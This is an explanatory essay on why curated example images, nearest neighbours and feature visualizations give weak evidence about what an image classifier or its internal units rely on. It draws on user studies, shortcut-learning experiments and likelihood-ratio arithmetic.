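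Ford and colleagues suggest that the neighbours made the errors look consistent. In one case the network labelled a 6 as a 0, and the neighbours were training images labelled 0 that looked like 6s. Someone who sees these can work out why the network made the mistake and may judge it less harshly. This is more useful to a developer, who can correct the training labels, than to someone who has to decide whether to accept the prediction.

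After rating the digits, participants filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the system as a whole. Their answers varied with the share of errors they had seen, but the neighbours had no detectable effect. In the first experiment, groups saw 3%, 30% or 60% wrong labels, and trust was much lower at 30% than at 3% but changed little between 30% and 60%. In the second, the shares were 4%, 12%, 20% and 28%, and the 4% group rated the system as more correct overall than every other group did.

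The network was right about 99% of the time, so the researchers had to collect errors from several runs to get enough, and then decide how many to show each group. Participants' trust therefore followed the error rate in the display, which was quite different from the network's real error rate. Ford and colleagues did not test a display without errors, but the results suggest that leaving out the errors would affect trust more than adding nearest neighbours to each prediction.

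Seeing more errors also made people more lenient about each one. Participants rated wrong labels 1.23 on average when 3% of the labels were wrong, 1.93 when 30% were, and 1.99 when 60% were. Ford and colleagues call this result counterintuitive.

### Accepting right labels and rejecting wrong ones

The most favourable evidence for example images comes from Yang and colleagues, in *How do visual explanations foster end users' appropriate trust in machine learning?* The study's 33 participants acted as assistant botanists. In each trial they saw a leaf and the species a classifier suggested, and chose whether to follow the suggestion. They did this both with and without example images, which the researchers arranged in a grid, a tree or a graph. The classifier was right in 20 of the 27 trials in each condition.

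Participants made good decisions more often when they saw examples. A good decision meant following a correct suggestion or rejecting a wrong one. Yang and colleagues report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A typical value for good decisions was 0.84, which is usually considered large. Participants also followed fewer wrong suggestions, with a d of about −1.0. With the most effective displays, nearly all their decisions were good, so they did better than if they had followed the classifier every time.

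This is evidence that examples can inform people, and the design of the displays probably helped. They included leaves from alternative species as well as the suggested one, so participants could notice when a leaf looked more like another species. Participants also learned after every trial whether the classifier had been right. Jones and colleagues' experiments with chat assistants showed how much this kind of feedback can matter. A display of correct predictions normally includes neither alternative classes nor feedback on errors.

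But people can make better decisions without understanding the classifier. Yang and colleagues showed the examples both as photographs and as charts of the 14 measurements that the classifier used, such as elongation. Participants did far better with the photographs (d = 1.90), even though these contained details the classifier had never received.

Participants could compare leaves by eye without knowing how the classifier compared them. Yang and colleagues think participants could not have understood the underlying process. The study therefore supports using examples to check individual labels, but not to check the evidence claim.

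Participants' sense of understanding also didn't always match their performance. They rated the grid as the easiest layout to understand, but they made better decisions with the tree when the examples were charts. Yang and colleagues recommend that researchers measure appropriate trust instead of trust alone.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports a larger test, which compared nearest neighbours with heatmaps and involved 320 members of the public and 11 machine learning researchers. Each participant saw a photograph, the label a network had given it and the network's confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. Some participants saw nothing else, while others also saw a heatmap or the three nearest training images from the predicted class.

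About half of the public participants worked with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 mostly everyday classes, and the rest with 120 breeds of dog. One third of the photographs had right labels and one third had wrong ones. The remaining third were adversarial images, whose pixels the researchers had altered slightly to make the network mislabel them. The average accuracy of participants' decisions was:

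| | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| With a Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| With an extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| With a salient-object heatmap | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| With three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, the neighbours did best, with a statistically significant advantage over the Grad-CAM and salient-object heatmaps, according to Nguyen and colleagues. A separate program produced the salient-object heatmap by marking the main object in the photograph, without using the classifier, yet it was about as helpful as Grad-CAM, which does use the classifier. Grad-CAM also tended to highlight the main object whether or not the label was right, which gave people little reason to change their minds.

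The small study of machine learning researchers found a difference in the same direction. The six who used nearest neighbours averaged 76.67%, and the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%. With so few people, the size of this difference is uncertain, and no researchers used the confidence score alone.

People shown nearest neighbours did significantly worse on dog breeds than people who saw only the confidence score. Every group that judged dog breeds did badly. A participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, since about two thirds of the labels were wrong.

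Before each question, every group, including the one with only confidence scores, saw a short definition of the predicted class and three random training images from it that the network had classified correctly and with high confidence. So the experiment measured what similar images add for someone who has already seen three typical ones. It can't show how people would have done without any example images.

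### Persuasion and information in the same experiment

The appendix to Nguyen and colleagues' paper gives separate results for right and wrong labels, leaving out the adversarial images. From these it is possible to work out how often people accepted each kind of label:

| | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, confidence only | 85.6% | 39.2% | 46.4 points |
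| ImageNet, nearest neighbours | 89.3% | 36.7% | 52.6 points |
| Dogs, confidence only | 75.1% | 58.3% | 16.8 points |
| Dogs, nearest neighbours | 79.6% | 67.0% | 12.6 points |

On ImageNet, seeing the neighbours led participants to accept more of the right labels and fewer of the wrong ones. On dogs, it led them to accept more labels of both kinds, and the increase was larger for wrong labels. The differences are only a few points, from groups of 30 to 35 people, but they show that the same sort of display can reduce acceptance of wrong labels on one set of images and increase it on another.

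Whether this counts as a failure depends on how many labels are wrong. Half of the labels in this table were wrong, a much higher share than in normal use. Nguyen and colleagues therefore estimated how accurate people would be if each kind of photograph appeared as often as it does in the original dataset.

In that dataset, the network labelled about 71% of the dog photographs correctly and confidently. People shown neighbours accepted 97.5% of these labels, while people shown only the confidence score accepted 86.7%. The group shown neighbours had an estimated accuracy of 82.9%, the highest of any group judging dogs and slightly better than the 81.1% of a simple rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence score.

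Like the doctor with the 1,000 X-rays, participants made more correct decisions by accepting more labels, because most labels were right. A hospital that cares only about the total number of correct decisions might reasonably prefer this display. But if a hospital employs a doctor to catch the classifier's errors, the display makes the doctor worse at that job.

The same estimate also weakens the case for neighbours over heatmaps. On natural ImageNet photographs at their usual frequencies, the best heatmap and the neighbours each improved accuracy by about four points over the confidence score alone. The neighbours' advantage was clearer on the researchers' deliberately difficult mix of images.

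### Why viewers need to know the subject

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference between ImageNet and dogs to what people could see. In one ImageNet case, the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The three nearest lorikeets all had a distinctive blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so people could reject the label even if they had never heard of a bee-eater. Neighbours also helped people confirm correct labels. In one photograph the animals were partly hidden, but close-up pictures of African hunting dogs let people recognise them.

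Dog breeds are harder because the nearest images from the wrong breed can look almost exactly like the dog being classified. In one of the paper's examples, the network labelled a Bernese mountain dog as a Gordon setter. Both are large dogs with black and tan coats. Three photographs of Gordon setters look like good support for the label unless the viewer knows which details separate the breeds.

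This explanation is plausible, but if knowledge is what matters, knowing the class should have helped participants more than it did in one result in the appendix. Before each trial, participants reported whether they already knew the class. Among people who saw nearest neighbours of dogs, accuracy was 56.35% for breeds they knew and 57.75% for breeds they didn't. On ImageNet, it was 76.46% for classes they knew and 74.32% for classes they didn't.

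People may have said they knew a breed when they had only heard of it or could picture a typical one, which isn't enough to tell it from a similar breed. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether participants could identify dogs, so their experiment can't show whether this happened. Yang and colleagues also found no clear effect of familiarity with leaves, although their participants could compare rival species directly and learned from feedback.

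Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tried to choose examples that people could use without knowing the subject. They tested 98 English speakers on handwritten digits from Kannada, a language of southern India with its own script. Nearest neighbours are a poor choice for this purpose. If a badly written digit ends up in the wrong class, its nearest neighbours in that class are likely to be other odd-looking digits, and the match will seem convincing. Ford and Keane therefore looked for typical members of the predicted class:

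1. For each class, they calculated a prototype $P$ by taking the median value of each pixel across all the training images in the class.
2. They used LIME to find the patches that mattered most for the network's predictions, and kept the patches that had the most effect across the class as a whole.
3. They scored each candidate training image $N$ by how much it differed from the prototype in those patches:

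$$L = \rho \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left\| M_i \odot (N - P) \right\|^2$$

4. They showed participants the three images with the lowest scores.

Here $M_i$ is a mask that equals 1 inside patch $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so only differences inside the patches count. Ford and Keane used seven masks and set the weight $\rho$ to 1. The image that the participant has to judge does not appear in the formula, so the chosen examples were further from that image than ordinary nearest neighbours were (6.87 versus 4.92 on average). They were closer to the prototype (4.14 versus 5.55).

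Each participant saw 36 predictions, half of them wrong, with either ordinary nearest neighbours or the new examples, and rated how correct each prediction was on a scale from 1 to 5. Wrong predictions averaged 2.83 with nearest neighbours and 2.49 with the new examples, while right predictions averaged 4.35 and 4.33, respectively. The new examples therefore made errors easier to notice without making people doubt the right labels. Participants also made faster and more accurate decisions with them.

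Even with the better examples, people only mildly disagreed with wrong predictions on average. Participants in the MNIST experiments rated wrong labels below 2 when they saw nearest neighbours, probably because they could read the digits. The experiments used different errors, so this comparison is rough. Ford and Keane had no group without examples, so their results can't show whether nearest neighbours were better or worse than no examples.

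Their result agrees with the earlier evidence that the most similar images can make an error look better than it is. It also suggests that a few typical images of the predicted class may be more useful than the closest matches for viewers who don't know the subject. Yang and colleagues' results suggest adding images from classes that the model could have confused with the predicted one.

A radiologist and a hospital manager can therefore draw different conclusions from the same X-ray classifier display. The radiologist may notice that a patient's lungs look unlike those in the three examples, while the manager may see four similar grey pictures and take them as support for the label.

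### Whether viewers notice what the model used

In all of these experiments, people judged whether labels were right. Ribeiro and colleagues also asked whether people could work out what a classifier based its predictions on. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

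The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct. The two errors were a wolf without snow labelled a husky and a husky in snow labelled a wolf. Both were conflict cases, and a viewer could have identified the snow as the cause by comparing them with the other photographs.

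The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME explanations, which showed the patches that most influenced each prediction, and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided whether each student mentioned snow or the background.

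| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The results from before the students saw explanations are the most relevant to example images. More than a third of the students trusted a classifier that was useless for its purpose, and more than half didn't mention the background, even though they had relevant training and the very small set of images included both kinds of revealing error. The 12 who mentioned snow also suggested other patterns that the classifier might have been using. At least five of the 17 who distrusted the classifier hadn't mentioned snow, so they must have had some other reason, perhaps that two of the ten predictions were wrong.

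The students' answers changed a lot after they saw the explanations, but the experiment can't show how much of that change the explanations caused. The same students answered the same questions twice, and Ribeiro and colleagues don't describe a control group that saw the photographs again without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, and others may have realised from the repeated questions that the researchers expected them to find something wrong.

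A control group that answered twice without seeing any explanations would have separated these effects. Still, it is hard to believe that a second look alone raised the number from 12 to 25, especially since the explanations highlighted the snow directly. Everyone recognises snow, whereas an explanation that highlighted a faint difference in exposure would have been harder to interpret.

Seeing more errors may not be enough either. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an experiment by Groce and colleagues with the newsgroup messages in which words such as "Posting" revealed the correct label. Participants looked at many of the classifier's mistakes but didn't notice the serious problems in the data. A mistake shows that something has gone wrong, but the viewer still has to think of a cause and check whether it fits the other examples.

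The choice of examples made a difference when people did have explanations. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers without machine learning expertise to choose between the original newsgroup classifier and a version without many of its accidental cues. The 100 workers in each condition saw a handful of messages with the most important words highlighted. Workers picked the better classifier more often when submodular pick had chosen the messages than when they were chosen at random. Submodular pick had also helped the simulated users, whose judgement was perfectly consistent, so its advantage doesn't seem to depend on that consistency.

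The researchers made sure that the students in the wolf experiment saw both conflict cases, but viewers of curated examples usually don't see such cases. If a developer had shown the students only the eight correct predictions, they would have seen every wolf in snow and every husky without it.

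## Why correct predictions cannot show which evidence was used

A program that recognised wolves by their faces would also have labelled all eight photographs correctly, so the students could not have distinguished it from the snow detector using those predictions alone. Every display of correct predictions has this problem to some degree, and we can work out how serious it is with simple arithmetic.

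### Comparing two explanations of one display

An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely when the first is true. Someone who suspects that a coin has two heads gets a little evidence for this when it lands heads, because a two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so half the time. Seeing that the coin is round gives them no evidence, because both kinds of coin are round.

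The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation $E$ favours one hypothesis over another:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(E \mid H_A)}{P(E \mid H_B)}$$

For the invented X-rays, $H_A$ is the hypothesis that the classifier works like Model A, which detects the lesion. $H_B$ is the hypothesis that it works like Model B, which detects only the hospital tag. A ratio above 1 favours Model A, and a ratio below 1 favours Model B. A viewer updates their opinion by multiplying their starting odds by the ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

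Philosophers call this the law of likelihood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, not their absolute size. A display can therefore be impressive and still have no weight as evidence.

Model A correctly labels 405 of the 450 sick patients with a tag, and Model B correctly labels all 450, including those 405. A curator who wants to show twelve of the 405 shared X-rays can use the same twelve for either model. Such a display has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A viewer who thought the two models equally plausible beforehand should still think so afterwards, however clear the lesions are.

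The classical school of statistics rejects the law of likelihood, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), on the blog Error Statistics, objects that comparing likelihoods doesn't tell anyone whether they have evidence for or against either hypothesis. Royall, the statistician named in the title, agreed that on the likelihood view an observation is never evidence about a single hypothesis.

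This dispute doesn't help the curator, because a result that both models were certain to produce doesn't test either of them. But the objection is a useful warning about favourable ratios, because evidence that strongly favours Model A over Model B may fit a third model equally well, such as one that looks for pacemaker wires.

### What the curator removes by keeping only correct predictions

The two models have the same number of correct predictions, but on different kinds of image:

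| | Correct predictions of Model A | Correct predictions of Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, tag | 405 | 450 |
| Diseased, no tag | 45 | 0 |
| Healthy, tag | 45 | 0 |
| Healthy, no tag | 405 | 450 |

Model B gets all 100 conflict cases wrong, so a curator who keeps only its correct predictions discards every image that could reveal its reliance on the tag. This happens even if the curator is honest and doesn't know about the tag. For Model A, the same rule removes only ten conflict cases.

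Suppose the curator is more careful and picks twelve X-rays at random from the sick patients that the model labelled correctly. Model A has 450 of these, of which 405 have a tag. The probability that all twelve have one is:

$$\frac{405}{450}\times\frac{404}{449}\times\cdots\times\frac{394}{439}\approx 0.28$$

For Model B, the probability is 1. If all twelve X-rays have a tag, the likelihood ratio is 0.28, which favours Model B by about 3.6 to 1. Model A will get this result in more than a quarter of draws, so a fair draw can make the better model look slightly worse.

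In the other 72% of draws from Model A, at least one patient has no tag. Model B could never produce such a display, so one untagged patient rules it out. But the viewer has to notice that one or two of the twelve X-rays lack a small mark in the corner, and realise that this matters. If the viewer notices only that all twelve X-rays show a lesion and have the correct label, the ratio is still 1.

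Even a viewer who notices an untagged patient can rule out only a model that relies entirely on the tag. Another model could usually follow the tag but sometimes respond to a very obvious lesion. Suppose it is right on 20 of the 100 conflict cases, including 10 sick patients, and on 880 of the other 900 images, so its accuracy is also 90%. If twelve of its correct predictions for sick patients are chosen at random, there is a 24% chance that at least one patient has no tag. Seeing an untagged patient therefore favours Model A over this mixed model by only 3 to 1.

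### What conflict cases add

The curator could instead draw 20 conflict cases at random and show all of them, whether the model was right or wrong. Model A would be right on about 18, the mixed model on about four, and Model B on none. Exactly 18 correct predictions would be more than a billion times more likely from Model A than from the mixed model.

This works because the curator chooses the images by their tags and diagnoses, without looking at the model's answers. The model can therefore fail, and it almost certainly will if it uses the tag.

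The conflict cases also have to be new to the model. Delzer and Bender trained networks on small collections in which they had made a shortcut agree with the label 98% of the time. One network had to detect breast cancer in microscope images from two hospitals whose images had different colour casts. Its 800 training images included 16 conflict cases, eight of each kind, and it labelled all 16 correctly. On new conflict cases, it was right only 9.2% of the time for the kind on which it did worse.

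Delzer and Bender attribute the perfect training scores to overfitting, meaning that the network had in effect memorised the exceptions. Those 16 training images would have looked like excellent evidence that the network ignored colour.

### How many correct images an accuracy claim needs

Correct predictions can support an accuracy claim if someone draws the images at random. Suppose a model's true error rate is $e$. The probability of no errors in $n$ random images is $(1-e)^n$, which falls as $e$ rises. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for $e$ gives the usual 95% upper bound on the error rate:

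$$e_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For large $n$, a model with an error rate above about $3/n$ has less than a 5% chance of classifying $n$ random images without a mistake.

| Random images, all labelled correctly | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A model that mislabels more than one image in five can still label twelve in a row correctly. A buyer who needs an error rate below 1% has to see about 300 random images labeled without error, far more than most displays contain.

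The bound doesn't apply to curated images. The formula $(1-e)^n$ assumes that each image could have been an error and that the viewer would then have seen it. If the curator removes errors, a display of twelve images will contain none as long as the model made at least twelve correct predictions, even if it was wrong on the other 988 images in a collection of 1,000. Adding more images hardly helps, because 300 curated successes only show that the model was right at least 300 times.

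Even with a proper random sample, the bound applies only to the model's error rate on images from the same population. Suppose every sick patient in some hospital has a tag and no healthy person does. Model B will label 300 random X-rays from that hospital without an error, and a buyer can justifiably conclude that its error rate there is probably below 1%, even though it ignores the lungs. A sample of 3,000 would lower the bound to 0.1%, but the claim that Model B uses the lungs would still be false.

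Accuracy can sometimes rule out complete reliance on a shortcut. In the invented collection, the tag agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of images, so a model that uses nothing else can't do better than 90%. If a random sample showed that a classifier was right 97% of the time, it would have to be using something besides the tag, though it might still be using the tag for most patients.

### Test sets from the same source

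Most developers also report a score on a held-out test set, which includes the errors a curator could leave out of a display. But a test set from the same source as the training set often contains the same shortcut, so a model can score well by using it.

This happened with the newsgroup classifiers that Ribeiro and colleagues trained. The original classifier scored higher than the cleaned version on the original test (94.0% against 88.6%), but lower on the new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). There were 819 new pages for each class, so chance would typically move each score by only about one point, far too little to explain the reversal.

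Making the original test larger would not have revealed the problem. The test messages came from the same newsgroups as the training messages, so words such as "Posting" were equally useful in both sets. A classifier that used these words could be expected to score well, and removing them lowered the score.

Reading examples would probably not have helped much either. Ribeiro and colleagues write that the problems with the data were not evident from the raw messages or the predictions. Many of the accidental words appeared in the message headers, but deleting the headers wasn't enough because the classifier could then use the names of people who posted often. The original classifier was still right on about 939 of the 1,638 new web pages, so a curator could have filled dozens of displays with correct predictions.

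People found the flaw more easily once they could see which words the classifier was using. In another experiment, online workers without machine learning expertise looked at the most important words in ten messages at a time and marked the ones to delete. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round. Its accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers had never seen those pages and averaged less than four minutes per round.

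Delzer and Bender found even larger drops with images. For each task below, they trained the network on a collection where the shortcut nearly always matched the label and kept the version that scored best on 200 validation images from the same collection. They then tested that version on a balanced set, which has equal numbers of all four combinations of shortcut and label, so half of its images are conflict cases.

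| Task and shortcut | Validation images | Balanced test | Worst group in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in tissue, with colour cast as the shortcut | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Brightness of a small square, with background brightness as the shortcut | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling faces, with the opacity of a watermark as the shortcut | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |

These networks behaved almost exactly like Model B. On a balanced test, Model B would score 50%, while Model A would still score 90%. Only four of the 200 validation images were conflict cases. The tissue network misclassified just two validation images, which were the only examples of one kind of conflict case. With so few conflict cases, a developer who saw 99% accuracy would have had little reason to suspect that the network depended on colour.

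The networks' scores dropped on the balanced tests because the shortcut no longer predicted the label, and a balanced sample of 200 images would have been enough to show this. The balanced tests were also much larger than the validation set, with between 1,600 and 19,400 images, but size doesn't explain the drop. A validation set of 20,000 images with 2% conflict cases would have given a more precise estimate of the same high score.

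Good results on several test sets don't protect against a flaw that all the sets share. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) examined models that answer written questions about tissue images, where the wording of the question can act as a shortcut. Without receiving any images, one model, PathGen-LLaVA, averaged 48.0% across several existing benchmarks and another averaged 43.8%, both far above random guessing. Part of each benchmark score came from the text, though this doesn't mean that the models ignore images when they have them.

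### Whether a large, varied gallery is enough

A developer might reply that twelve examples are too few and offer several hundred, showing large and small lesions in young and old patients, photographed on different machines. The developer might argue that if the classifier is right on all of them, only the lesion could explain its success.

This is a good argument if the images vary in the right way. To rule out the tag, the gallery has to include sick patients without one and healthy people with one, and the model has to label them correctly. More generally, if every cue except the lesion varies independently of the diagnosis, no other cue can help the model, so a high score must come from the lesion. The gallery doesn't need every combination of cues. A few hundred random X-rays would be enough if a coin toss had decided who got a tag.

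A larger gallery can also help when the link between tag and diagnosis is imperfect. A random gallery of 300 correct predictions from Model A would contain about 30 conflict cases, while one from Model B would contain none. Viewers who sorted the images by tag and diagnosis could tell the models apart with near certainty, but they would have to know that the tag was worth sorting by and that the curator had chosen the images at random.

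Varying the images in other respects does not remove the link. The 405 tagged patients whom both models label correctly could include men and women of every age, with lesions of every size in either lung. They would all still have a tag, so the gallery would be as compatible with Model B as the original twelve images were.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives an extreme example from translation. Spanish nouns have a grammatical gender, so a model translating "the doctor" into Spanish has to choose one. Suppose that in the available sentences all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A unit inside the model that activates on these sentences might be responding to the profession or to the gender. More sentences of the same kind can't settle which it is, but sentences about women who are doctors or men who are not could.

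If a gallery shows only sick patients, a model that calls everyone sick will get every image right. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested this with models that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One set of 452 questions were all about findings that were present, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. A language model that never received the X-rays scored 91.8% on this set. Gemma-4-26B, which did receive them and had the highest accuracy of the five image-and-text models on the full set of questions, scored 4.5 points lower.

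The same language model scored 46.4% on another 1,400 questions, where "no" was the right answer slightly more often than "yes". The first set covered many patients, but the wording of each question was enough to give the answer. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds the same weakness in standard medical benchmarks, which mostly ask about findings that are present, and calls for pairs of images that differ only in the finding.

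Lotfinia and colleagues also created something like conflict cases by keeping each question but replacing the X-ray with one from another patient for whom the opposite answer was correct. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, had answered 1,070 of these questions correctly with the original X-rays, but it changed none of those answers after the swap because it answered "yes" to every question. Four other systems changed between 48% and 60% of their correct answers, so they were using the images, though not reliably. Lotfinia and colleagues found that the systems were no more confident about answers that depended on the relevant part of the X-ray, so a curator could not have picked out those answers by looking for high confidence.

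Conflict cases can also be too rare in a large collection to be noticed. In another of Delzer and Bender's tasks, a network had to recognise blond hair after training on images that included very few blond men. Only 165 of the 20,260 faces in the test set were of blond men. The network was right on 86.9% of the whole set but on only 40.6% of the blond men. Twelve random images from this set would include a blond man only about 9% of the time, and the overall score would hardly change if the network got every blond man in the set wrong.

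It may be sensible to assume that a radiologist who diagnoses patients correctly is looking at the lesions and not at the corner of the film. A developer has less reason to assume that a successful classifier learned about lesions rather than tags, because neural networks tend to rely on simple cues when several cues predict the label, as Delzer and Bender explain. In their task with the squares, the network relied almost entirely on the background, even though it could have used the brightness of the small square, which was the correct cue and not a difficult one.

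A developer who suspects the tag can collect cases where the tag and the diagnosis conflict, or add and remove the tag on the same X-ray. Images from other hospitals may also help if tags there don't follow the diagnosis. But a gallery balanced for tags can still have darker exposures for most of the sick patients, and nobody will balance the exposures until someone suspects that the classifier uses them.

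## Example images for the parts inside a network

A developer who can't think of every cue to balance may look inside the network instead. Finding a unit that responds to lesions would seem to be better evidence than another hundred correct labels. The usual way to find out what a unit responds to is another dataset search, which ranks images by that unit's activation instead of by the classifier's final scores:

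1. Run every image in a collection through the network and record the unit's activation. Many image networks are convolutional, which means that they slide small filters across the image. A unit in such a network is often a channel, which produces a number for each position in the image, and researchers average these to get one number per image.
2. Sort the images by this number.
3. Look at the top few, often nine or ten.
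4. Name what they have in common, such as "dog fur" or "wheels".

The name is a guess based on a very small and extreme part of the collection. Suppose a network trained on the invented X-rays has one unit that is fully active on all 500 X-rays with a lesion, and another that is fully active on all 500 with a hospital tag. Lesion and tag occur together in 450 patients, so if twenty images are drawn for either unit, about 18 will show both. A viewer looking for lesions will probably call both units lesion units.

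Even a correct name for a unit does not show that the network uses what the unit detects as evidence for the label. The unit may hardly affect the label, like the hospital information in the tissue-slide model.

### Real images and synthesised ones

Researchers can also make images that activate a unit instead of searching for them. They start with random noise, calculate how the unit's activation would change with each pixel, adjust the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeat. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that this separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies the causes. For the invented tag unit, the procedure wouldn't push the pixels toward a lesion, because a lesion wouldn't raise the activation.

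They also make a case for real images. Synthesis generally gives one extreme example, while a collection of real images contains many different ones that activate the unit to different degrees. For one unit, the synthesised picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When the researchers generated several pictures that were required to differ, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to fur. The real images supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, so no simple name fits it.

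Synthesised pictures also depend on researchers' choices. Without constraints, the procedure produces noise and fine patterns that don't occur in real life, so researchers add rules that favour natural-looking pictures. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that stronger rules make the pictures more realistic but bring back the risk of misleading correlations. They place ordinary dataset images at the most strongly constrained end of this range.

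Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that people can also deliberately build a network whose synthesised pictures are misleading. They found some reason to doubt synthesised pictures from ordinary networks too, because these networks process them very differently from natural images.

Synthesised inputs can activate a neuron far more strongly than real ones. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, synthesised inputs for 924 neurons of BERT, a language model, and also found the single word that activated each neuron most. On average, the word produced about 3% of the activation that the synthesised input did. The researchers take this as a sign that the best word fails to capture what a neuron encodes, but it could also mean that synthesised inputs show how the neuron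 behaves under conditions that never arise in use.

### What people can predict from the images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether natural images or feature visualizations better help people predict what activates a unit, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In each trial, participants saw reference images for one unit, some with very high activation and some with very low. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

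The ten participants in the first experiment were right 92% of the time with real reference images and 82% with synthesised ones, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the real images. Without any reference images, their accuracy was close to chance.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number and kind of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% for real images and 64% for synthesised ones. With nine images from each end of the activation range, it was 91% and 72%. Adding more images and including ones with low activation both helped. People with experience of such networks did no better than people without it.

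This result favours real images, but Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could by taking the test photographs from the two extremes. The result also doesn't settle the argument about causes, because someone can match a photograph of a car on a road to nine others like it without knowing whether the unit responds to the wheels or the road.

Members of the same group later tested whether people could predict how covering part of an image would affect a unit's activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the unit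 more. If synthesised pictures isolate causes, they should be especially helpful in this task.

| Reference images | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Synthesised | 68% |
| Real, or real in combination with other kinds | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

The paper's results section gives 67% for synthesised pictures, which makes the difference from real images even smaller, and that difference wasn't statistically significant anyway. Two simple rules that ignore the reference images did nearly as well, at about 63% each. One was to choose the copy in which the main object remained visible, and the other was to choose the copy whose square covered the less varied part of the picture. Both kinds of reference image therefore added little to what people could guess from the photograph itself.

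Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only slightly better, so careless participants don't explain the result. The squares may partly explain it, because they all had the same size and shape and couldn't always cover exactly the part that mattered.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether larger and more accurate networks have units that are easier to read. They repeated the choice between two photographs for 767 units across nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million adjustable values, and some had learned from 400 million images instead of one million.

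With real reference images, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, although the networks' accuracy as classifiers ranged from about 60% to 85%. The researchers couldn't test the largest vision model of the time, but nothing in their results suggested that it would be different.

They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by taking the test photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. The reference images stayed the same. In a collection of 100,000 photographs, only about 1,000 activate a unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile. Accuracy nevertheless fell sharply, and with synthesised reference images it fell almost to chance.

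A unit might respond to one thing at its highest activations and to something else at lower ones, which would make the harder task unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues checked and found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. The participants had learned to recognise a unit's most extreme images, but this helped them much less with the rest.

### A neuron with three apparent meanings

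The top examples also depend on the collection searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences by how strongly they activated single neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and cases. A researcher with only one of these collections could have confidently labeled the neuron by the pattern found there.

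To find out how common this was, two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of top sentences for neurons but in only 4 of the 29 random sets, so they were not simply imagining the patterns. But the patterns changed with the collection, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections.

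Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked sentences by random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons in the layer. Both annotators found a pattern in 27 of those 33 sets, about as often as for single neurons. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has a special role.

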